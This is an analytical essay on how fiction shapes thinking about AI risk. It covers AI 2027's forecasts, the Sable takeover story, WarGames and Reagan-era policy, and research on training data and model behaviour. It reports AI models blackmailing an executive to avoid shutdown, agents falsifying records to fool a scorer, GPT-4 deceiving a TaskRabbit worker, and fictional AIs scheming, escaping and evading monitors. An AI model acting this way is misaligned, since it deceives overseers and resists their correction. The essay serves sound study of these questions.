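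In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, says that people who bring up *The Terminator* in an argument about AI usually treat it as a historical case rather than a prophecy, as if Skynet had started a nuclear war on another planet. He first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence*. He once caught himself making the same mistake. Someone had cited one of Vinge's characters as a sign that linking brains to computers wouldn't add much intelligence, and Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that the character wasn't real, and that Vinge might have made him weak for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected of the technology.

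His deeper complaint is that a story has to follow a single line of events. A forecaster can admit ignorance or assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist can't give the hero a weapon that is 30% likely to be a sword and 20% likely to be a crowbar.

A film also gives the discussion an arbitrary starting point. Singling out one future from about a million equally likely ones takes 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions, because each answer can at best halve the possibilities. Anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has left all of that narrowing to screenwriters whose aim was to entertain.

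These objections show that a story isn't evidence for a danger, but they don't justify dismissing a danger because it resembles a story. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, and a physicist who later dismissed them as science fiction would have been wrong.

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a related distortion called good-story bias. If people judge what is realistic partly by the films and novels they know, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good stories. Bostrom suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, without warning and without a successor. Such a film "wouldn't be much fun to watch," but the scenario may be much more probable than one in which heroes defeat an army of robots.

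Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, 90 of them dull and 10 dramatic (these figures are invented). If writers write one story about each of the dramatic futures and about only three of the dull ones, 77% of the stories will be dramatic, although only 10% of the futures are.

Bostrom does not measure the bias, and calls the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous. He thinks correcting for the bias might raise people's estimate of the total danger, because they have been ignoring disasters that nobody makes films about.

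### Ten likely steps

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that adding detail to an account can make it seem more probable, even though it makes the account less probable. They had asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Both events can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

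People make this mistake less often when they are asked for a number of cases out of 100. But novel readers aren't asked for numbers, and novels give them many reasons for why events happen.

Suppose a story about a runaway machine has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. At 80% a step, it falls to about 11%. A reader could therefore find every step convincing and still be wrong to expect the story to come true.

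The 35% is the chance that every step in the story happens. If one of the steps fails, people may still lose control of the machine in some other way. If that happens in 30% of those cases, the total chance of losing control is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.3, or about 55%. Showing that a particular story is unlikely therefore doesn't show that the danger is small.

The arithmetic is also easy to abuse, because splitting an event into many steps and slightly underestimating the probability of each can make almost any event look improbable. For example, a letter has to go through perhaps ten steps between the postbox and the doormat. Someone who cautiously gave each step a 90% chance of success would conclude that most letters get lost. The post office delivers nearly all of them, so the real figure for each step must be above 99%.

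### What a story can establish

A single coherent example is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. "With Folded Hands" refutes the claim that a machine must be either malicious or stupid to ruin people's lives, because its humanoids ruin lives and are neither. The story doesn't show that anyone could build a humanoid, or that a company trying to build a helpful robot would be likely to end up with one.

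Readers have to check the coherence for themselves, since an exciting plot can cover a gap such as Skynet's unexplained wish to stay on.

A story can also expose an assumption hidden in a plan. A plan to switch off a machine if it misbehaves works only if people can live without the machine. In "The Machine Stops", everyone would suffocate without it. The story can't show whether a real hospital could manage without its computers, but it gives the people who run the hospital a reason to find out. Because the story doesn't need to be likely to do this, exposing such assumptions is perhaps the most practical use of fiction for anyone planning ahead.

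The third use is the thought experiment, in which an author changes one thing and holds the rest steady. In "The Evitable Conflict", people have peace and plenty and lose only the power to choose anything else. Readers who still object have learned that they value the choice itself and not just what it gets them. That supports a claim about values or the meaning of "control", but it is not evidence of how real machines will behave.

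Writers can bias a thought experiment, often without meaning to. Part of the horror of "With Folded Hands" comes from the brain surgery, so a reader might mistake disgust at the surgery for an objection to the humanoids' aims. One test is to change a detail and see whether readers would still reach the same judgement. If the humanoids instead calmed people with pleasant conversation that nobody could refuse to listen to, many readers would probably still object.

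### Are the stories about companies?

Two science fiction writers argued in December 2017 that people who fear runaway machines are really describing business. One of them, Ted Chiang, discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world with strawberry fields. In an essay for BuzzFeed News, Chiang replied that technology start-ups also try to grow exponentially and crush competitors while ignoring the consequences. He thinks their founders imagine a superintelligence as a more successful version of their own company. In his view, both the imaginary machine and real companies lack insight, the ability to step back and consider whether a goal makes sense.

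Charles Stross made a similar argument in a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He called companies "slow AIs", artificial creations that pursue goals such as profit and can outlive everyone who works for them.

This reading fits *R.U.R.*, where the managers blame demand for the number of Robots they have sold, and "Autofac", where factories keep delivering to customers who beg them to stop. It fits "The Machine Stops" less well because Forster's world has no firms or prices.

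Explaining the fear of AI as a reflection of how start-ups behave doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good also raised the worry, and neither was running a start-up at the time. If companies do pursue narrow goals at the public's expense, that is a reason to worry more about AI, because companies choose what to train it for.

The comparison also leaves out what holds companies back. A company is made of people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go on strike. Meetings slow its decisions, and a court can break it up, as the US Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911. A machine that did the same work without staff would lack most of those limits. Chiang could still argue that talk of future machines distracts from regulating present companies. Sometimes it may, though a law that lets inspectors into AI laboratories would help with both present companies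 and future machines.

Amanda Gefter's Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) makes a broader version of the argument. It holds that tales of AI wanting to survive, seize resources and manipulate people reveal more about the nature of the humans who tell them than about language models. It opens with an anecdote that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television. In his version, GPT-4 couldn't solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out robots, so it hired a human through the website TaskRabbit and claimed to have poor eyesight when the worker grew suspicious.

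Gefter calls this account wildly misleading. The researchers who ran the test had pointed GPT-4 to TaskRabbit and carried out the steps it couldn't perform itself, although GPT-4 seems to have come up with the excuse about eyesight on its own. Good-story bias can evidently affect accounts of true events too, since the anecdote became more frightening as retellings left out the researchers' help.

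But one exaggerated anecdote can't show that manipulation by AI is imaginary. Three months after the essay appeared, the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified their own records to fool a scorer, without any researcher suggesting it. Gefter's point about the will to survive is better supported, because those agents were mostly trying to pass a test, not to stay switched on.

### A forecast written as a story

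Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues wrote *AI 2027* (2025) as a story with the stated goal of predictive accuracy, even though adding detail makes a story less likely to come true. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the result to make it more engaging. Tversky and Kahneman's work suggests that this is a reason for caution, because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is.

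The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, published an earlier scenario in 2021 that covered the years up to 2026. It correctly predicted models reasoning step by step, training runs costing $100 million and American limits on chip exports. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Alexander's own blog, Astral Codex Ten, lists some misses. Kokotajlo had predicted the export limits more than a year too late and AI's mastery of the board game Diplomacy about three years too late.

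In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. By 2027 the models no longer reason in words, and the staff can't follow most of what they do. Training rewards the models for succeeding at research and for looking honest to overseers who understand less and less. Perfil's *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* quotes the passage in which AIs that had previously only lied to people begin plotting to gain power over them. Agent-4, the model at that stage, is assigned to make its successor safe but plans to make it loyal to Agent-4. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence of this plan, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide what to do.

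In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because a Chinese company is close behind. Agent-4's successor wins everyone's trust and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that people take for a peace treaty. In 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, which Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote afterwards because they wanted a more hopeful branch, the committee restricts Agent-4 and later shuts it down. OpenBrain goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and these models obey. The committee then controls the most powerful technology in history, so most people have still lost control, though to other people rather than to machines.

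In episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, another of the five, accepts that a more detailed scenario is less likely to come true, but he thinks a specific course of events is still worth working out. This seems right if readers use the scenario to find questions, since it is hard to see in a vague forecast where a plan might fail, but it is a poor defence if they remember only the one future it describes.

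### Marking the forecast

One clear advantage of detail is that others can check it. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* concluded that the quantities in the scenario had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. The scenario predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue did slightly better than predicted. The group, which consists largely of the people who wrote the scenario, judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on pace. One exception was the prediction that OpenBrain would lead its rivals by three to nine months, since real companies were at most about two months apart.

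The 65% figure depends on some choices. Averaging all 15 numerical predictions gives 75%, but seven of them are about computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. The group had also published a graph that contained an error. The length of coding tasks AI could complete was growing at 66% of the pace predicted in that graph, but at 104% of the pace predicted by the group's model. In July 2026 the group raised its overall estimate to about 75%.

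Its forecasts then changed quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expected dates had become only slightly earlier. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if METR was right, the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Three months before, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by then. They now all think it likely that 2027 will bring an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. Lifland's central estimate had been about 2030. Forecasters should revise their forecasts after surprising evidence, but a three-year change in three months shows that the earlier date was not very firm.

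Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI's work inside their companies. With an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates that the original scenario overestimated the length of real tasks AI could handle by a factor of more than 100. Closing a 100-fold gap would take fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years at one doubling every four months, but Naam finds that the gap is widening.

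Both findings could be true. They come from different companies, and AI could speed up research by doing thousands of short tasks for people who still plan the work. But Agent-4 takes over in the story because it does long stretches of research that nobody follows. If Naam's figures are right, they are more direct evidence against that mechanism than METR's estimate is for it.

### Why speed doesn't settle the ending

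Suppose someone gives slow progress a 50% chance, fast progress ending in a takeover 25%, and fast progress that people keep under control 25%, and assumes that slow progress never leads to a takeover. If progress turns out to be fast, the slow future is ruled out and the other two rise to 50% each, which doubles the chance of a takeover. Further evidence of speed can't raise that chance any more, because progress is equally fast in both remaining futures.

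Telling those two apart requires evidence about the machines' goals and whether people can correct them. In a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong, a reader argued that people can grade predictions about benchmark scores and revenue precisely, but can't grade a claim that a model is safe until something goes badly wrong. This slightly overstates the problem, because tests and smaller accidents give some information. The Hugging Face agents' attempts to fool a scorer fit the early part of *AI 2027*, in which models lie to get better ratings. They are much weaker evidence for the later part, since investigators found few signs of intent to deceive people and no signs of a plan to take power.

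Forecasters disagree even about what benchmark scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that two forecasters can expect the same results and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because one thinks benchmarks are a weaker guide to it.

The ending is also hard to mark because people don't agree on what it would be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland's worry in November that humanity might "no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". A commenter asked what that meant in practice and suggested it might mean AI preventing people from shutting it down. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases for human extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. Unless a forecaster says whose control will be lost and over what, nobody will be able to tell in a year whether the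 forecast was right.

Slow AI progress through 2027 wouldn't refute the takeover in *AI 2027* either. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of that year and that AI still won't be meaningfully improving itself. If so, *AI 2027* will have been wrong about the date. But when the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, while thinking it more likely than not that it would arrive later.

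### Sable

Yudkowsky himself used fiction in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares. The middle of the book is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. While working on mathematical problems overnight, Sable finds a way to protect its goals from upcoming training. It later escapes to other computers, steals money and gets people to work for it. Then it releases a virus that causes cancer. People need AI to design the treatments, so they give it more and more computing power, until it no longer needs them and everybody dies.

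Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to go this way. They claim to predict only the ending, just as someone can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. This is consistent with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2007. Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps doesn't undermine their prediction, since they don't need any particular step to happen.

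The drawback is that the story can't serve as evidence for its ending. The case for it rests entirely on the book's arguments, chiefly that training gives AI goals nobody chose and that a superintelligence would pursue instrumental goals at people's expense. People are sure an ice cube will melt because they have seen many melt, but nobody has seen a superintelligence act, so confidence about the ending has to come from disputed theory.

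The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a review that the book relies too heavily on a sudden jump in ability. If AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems and correct their faults before stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a machine that can't take over is a poor test of one that can, and engineers would have to get the first dangerous one right without practice. That difficulty is real, partly because of the treacherous turn, but it only makes earlier tests less informative, and the claim in the book's title holds only if those tests are nearly worthless.

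Readers have already found several mistakes in *AI 2027*. The Sable story is harder to check because it gives no dates, and nobody would survive to confirm its ending if it came true. In both stories, the AI (Sable or Agent-4) reasons in a form that its makers can't read, an assumption engineers can check now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, reasoned in words, which is how investigators learned what most of them were trying to do.

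## What the stories do to readers, governments and AI models

Stories about machines can change how people treat real ones, even if the stories prove nothing about them. Political scientists have used surveys to look for such effects, and one journalist traces American policy on computer security to a single film. AI companies have a newer reason to care, because they train their models on huge collections of text that include many stories about machines turning on people.

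### Do films make people fear killer robots?

Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a treaty against them often call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons complain that the term exploits fears people got from films. Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested this claim in an experiment published in 2018, which they summarise on the politics site Good Authority.

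Young and Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans what they thought of autonomous weapons and which films and series they had seen from a list of hits, several of which featured killer robots. Half the sample answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction in mind when they answered the questions about weapons. Young and Carpenter also varied the wording to see whether the phrase "killer robots" put people off.

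Neither change significantly affected the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if they had answered the film questions first. When people explained their views in their own words, most gave moral or tactical reasons, and only a few mentioned science fiction. Young and Carpenter conclude that Americans dislike these weapons mainly because of what the weapons would do.

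Watching a lot of science fiction may not cause people to oppose the weapons, because people who already distrust military machines may enjoy films in which such machines run amok. The effect of question order is better evidence, since Young and Carpenter decided which order each person got. It suggests that reminding fans of the films hardens their views, though fans were only a small part of the sample.

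The lack of an effect on everyone else is easy to overstate. If 500 people in each half answer a yes-or-no question and opinion is evenly split, the halves must differ by about six percentage points for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard. A real effect of three points would probably go undetected. The film questions also only remind people of stories they already know. Nearly every American adult has come across the Terminator, so researchers have hardly anyone unfamiliar with it to use as a comparison group.

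Experiments that show people a story test its effect more directly. In one, people who watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role had a clearer idea of such robots afterwards than people who watched a different film. Those with a clearer idea also tended to associate the robots more closely with themselves, so a film can make robots seem less strange.

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports another set of experiments, on dystopian fiction. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, including violent and illegal acts, but they showed no sign of trusting their political system less. People seem to have learned what a hero may do rather than what governments are like. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same holds for stories about machines. If it does, *Terminator 2* would do more to suggest that blowing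 up a laboratory is a reasonable response than to convince viewers that computers will revolt.

*The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research up to 2025, finds that science fiction gives people a shared frame of reference for thinking about AI, but that its effect on the public depends heavily on context. That fits these results, which give little support to the idea that films have frightened the public into opposing a technology it would otherwise welcome.

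### WarGames and the President

In John Badham's film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager, David Lightman, is looking for computer games to play over the phone line when he unknowingly connects to the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles. The military has given it control because too many officers refused to launch during a drill. Lightman starts a game of nuclear war, and the computer, which doesn't distinguish the game from reality, tries to win it with real missiles.

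Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, says that the film *WarGames* directly influenced American policy on cyberattacks and computer surveillance. In his account, President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. Four days later, he described the plot to a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was "much worse than you think." Fifteen months of memos and working groups followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

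Records confirm the screening and the directive. The War Zone, a military news site, links the screening to the Reagan Library's list of films the couple watched, and the directive is public. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was at the screening, says that Nancy Reagan asked afterwards whether the film's events could really happen, and that the President later brought the film up with congressmen. Vessey's answer is less well documented. It comes from Kaplan, who drew on interviews and published his account more than thirty years later.

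The link between Reagan's question and the directive is the hardest part to establish. The CIA's copy of an early draft, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a cover sheet dated 7 September. According to the cover sheet, a National Security Council staff member had convened a small group to rewrite President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, less than twelve weeks after Reagan asked his question. Neither the draft nor the cover sheet mentions the film.

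The cover sheet notes that the draft covered computers as well as telecommunications, which greatly changed its scope. The President may have prompted this by asking about hackers, but the National Security Agency, which prepared the first draft, also stood to gain authority over more machines. The final version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), made the agency's director responsible for both computers and telecommunications. It explains that the distinction between the two was disappearing and that foreign countries were already exploiting weaknesses in these systems.

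Officials had other reasons to act. In the summer of 1983, the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. In April 1984, a House subcommittee produced a report on computer security, which GAO, Congress's auditor, later cited in testimony about the directive. The film probably sped up a revision that would have come eventually, and may have helped widen it.

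Weinberg denies that films changed Reagan's views on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, which he had formed long before. This is compatible with Kaplan's account, because the directive covers neither subject. Congress may have been more open about the influence of *WarGames*. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from the film at hearings on the first federal laws against hacking, in 1984.

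Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected that the directive gave a spy agency power over civilian computers, and Congress passed a law that took much of that power away. MEL Magazine says that the committee the directive called for never met because of such worries. That looks doubtful, since NTISS's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) shows that the system set up by the directive was issuing national policies two years after it.

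The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation who had been warning the Defense Department about intruders for years. Ware told them that officers would leave a connection open so they could work from home at the weekend. His warning then reached President Reagan through the film. Reagan sensibly used the film as a reason to ask a question, and people who knew the real computers answered it.

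But the government responded to only half of the plot. The film is about a runaway machine, yet its best-documented political effect was on hacking. Better security helps against misuse such as a break-in, but a computer that mistakes a game for a war would be just as dangerous however well it was secured. One of the writers recalls that the general in charge of the real command centre liked the film's message about keeping people involved in nuclear decisions, and told them, "I sleep well at night knowing that I'm in charge." The published text of NSDD-145 does not address how much authority to give a computer.

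### Blackmail at a company that didn't exist

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which AI models handled the email of a fictional company. In the best-known version, the researchers gave the model a goal, such as serving American interests. The emails showed that an executive called Kyle was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately left the model few ways to protect its goal other than blackmail. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail Kyle in 96% of runs, and several other companies' models did so in about 80%.

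A model that resists being switched off recalls HAL and Skynet. In one transcript, the model's reasoning includes the line "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so", where "do so" means serve American interests. Omohundro predicted this reasoning for any machine with a goal. But a model trained on many stories about such machines could produce the same sentence by imitation. The transcript alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

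In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) asked whether the blackmail came from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, or from its later training as a helpful and harmless assistant. The later training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, either directly or as a side effect of teaching other skills. Or it might have failed to prepare the model for such situations, since nearly all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the blackmail tests the model had to act by itself with an email account.

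Kutasov and colleagues think the gap was largely responsible. In their view, a model without suitable training falls back on what it learned in pretraining, treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story, and acts as an AI in such a story typically would. They say it "most likely" learned how such AIs behave from science fiction.

They offer some evidence for the gap. In a related test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so the safety training seems partly tied to the Claude character. They also found that further training with rewards improved a smaller model's behaviour, which counts against the idea that rewards had caused the bad behaviour. But those rewards were for harmlessness, so the experiment can't rule out that rewards for other skills, such as finishing a task by any means, had made behaviour worse.

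One of Anthropic's earlier results doesn't fit the explanation well. In the 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only about 7% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. A model that was only playing a part should have played it in a test too. Still, noticing a test isn't the same as treating a prompt as a story, and characters in stories usually believe their situation is real.

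### Better stories as a remedy

Kutasov and colleagues tried to change the model's expectations with new fiction. They had a language model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. They narrated the AI's thoughts as it kept calm or set limits.

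Training on stories alone, about a hundred novels' worth of text, significantly reduced bad behaviour across the tests. In a larger experiment, stories combined with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues don't know what made the stories work. They suspect the healthy habits of mind mattered, but accept that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

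Another remedy worked well without any stories about AI. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives thoughtful advice. The average rate of bad behaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to about 1%. Training on 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests only reduced it to 15%. The fall to 19% came from a different experiment, so these figures don't show that advice works better than stories, but they do show that a remedy can work without addressing the supposed cause.

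### Four versions of a small model

Testing whether writing about AI causes models to behave badly requires training them from the start on different texts. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using small models with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained one model on ordinary text, mostly from the web. For another, they filtered out text about AI, including passages about evil machines, and the filter removed about 9% of the pretraining text. They trained two more on the ordinary text with about 1% of invented documents added, describing AIs that behaved badly in one case and well in the other.

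Tice and colleagues then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of which they counted as misaligned, meaning it went against what people would want. In one question, based on *AI 2027*, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. One set of questions came from articles and similar sources, and the invented documents described the same kinds of situation. The other set came from textbooks. They wrote no documents for that set, so they could use it to test whether what a model had learned carried over to new situations.

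| Text used in training | Misaligned choices, first set | Misaligned choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI improved the answers on both sets. This is good evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes a small model behave somewhat worse, at least when it answers questions. Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones, and the benefit carried over to the second set.

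Adding bad examples raised the rate from 45% to 51% on the first set but made no difference on the second, which doesn't fit the theory well. The model given these examples may have learned bad answers to particular questions without becoming worse in general.

A score of 51% also doesn't show a strong preference for bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues asked every question with the answers in both orders, so a model that ignored the question and always chose the first answer would score 50%. A model that had learned to act like Skynet should score well above that. Ordinary writing about AI seems to weaken a small model's preference for good behaviour rather than teach it to prefer bad behaviour.

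Surprisingly, after further training as an assistant, the model trained on extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. However, bad examples added only towards the end of pretraining made the finished assistant worse. Good examples helped more consistently. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model trained on them made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

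Multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does when it has access to an email account, and these models were too weak for a test with one. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

### Is science fiction to blame?

Neither study separates the harm done by fiction from the harm done by other writing about AI. Tice and colleagues' filter removed news, research and stories, and their invented bad examples ranged from research papers to film summaries. Many of the most detailed descriptions of AIs deceiving people come from safety researchers trying to prevent such deception. A model could also have learned blackmail from stories and news about people threatening to expose each other's affairs.

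Tice and colleagues separately tested two kinds of fiction as a remedy: classic novels rewritten to include a friendly AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, and stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. Both did worse than documents that described AIs making the right choice in dangerous situations. One reason may be that most of a novel is plot and scenery. Another may be that a small model can't apply the example of a kind AI character in a novel to a decision about its own successor. Anthropic's stories worked better, perhaps because its models were larger or because the stories explained the AI's reasons.

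If gentle fiction does little to improve a small model, grim fiction may do little to make one worse, but nobody has tested that. A direct test would train one model without fiction about AI and another without non-fiction about AI, then compare both with a model trained on everything. Training each of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, which a large AI company could easily afford.

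So far, there is good evidence that writing about AI affects how models behave, at least for small models. It is still a guess, though a reasonable one, that science fiction is mainly responsible for the blackmail.

### Should authors write differently?

Some people want different stories. Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, argued in the New York Times that tales of killer robots are a dangerous way to think about AI, because stories influence how people decide such systems should operate. A group called Hyperstition has collected hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs, and Tice and colleagues used some of them in their experiments. The case for such stories is that if models learn what an AI is like partly from fiction, many stories about murderous computers will teach them badly, and adding some better examples takes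 little effort.

Others think this is the developers' job. The AI researcher Alex Turner, whose 2025 essay drew attention to the problem, proposed that developers filter or label the text they train on. They are in a better position to act than novelists are. A novel of 100,000 words comes to about 130,000 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. Tice and colleagues used language models to write about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples, the length of some 42,000 novels, and added them to the training text. No novelist could make much difference by comparison. A very famous story has more influence than its length suggests, because people retell it in reviews and jokes, but its author can't know in advance that it will be famous.

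Kinder stories could also give human readers less warning of danger. *WarGames* got a president's attention because it was alarming, and a film about a perfectly behaved computer would not have led him to question a general. Developers don't need authors to give up such warnings, since adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones.

An author who wants to help can do so without making the story dull. Many of the documents that helped most in Tice and colleagues' experiments describe an AI that considers doing something wrong and decides against it, and Kutasov and colleagues found that examples work better when they include the reasons. A thriller can easily contain such a scene, and HAL's sacrifice in *2010* is close to one. Writing these scenes seems good but not obligatory, since writers mostly had no say in whether companies trained models on their books. The companies should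 deal with the consequences.

The case for restraint is stronger when a text contains instructions that work. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter out detailed accounts of how people monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use them to work out when someone is watching. Such details are more common in research papers than in novels. But a novelist who learned a reliable way for an AI to escape its monitors would have good reason to change a step, as crime writers sometimes do with poisons.
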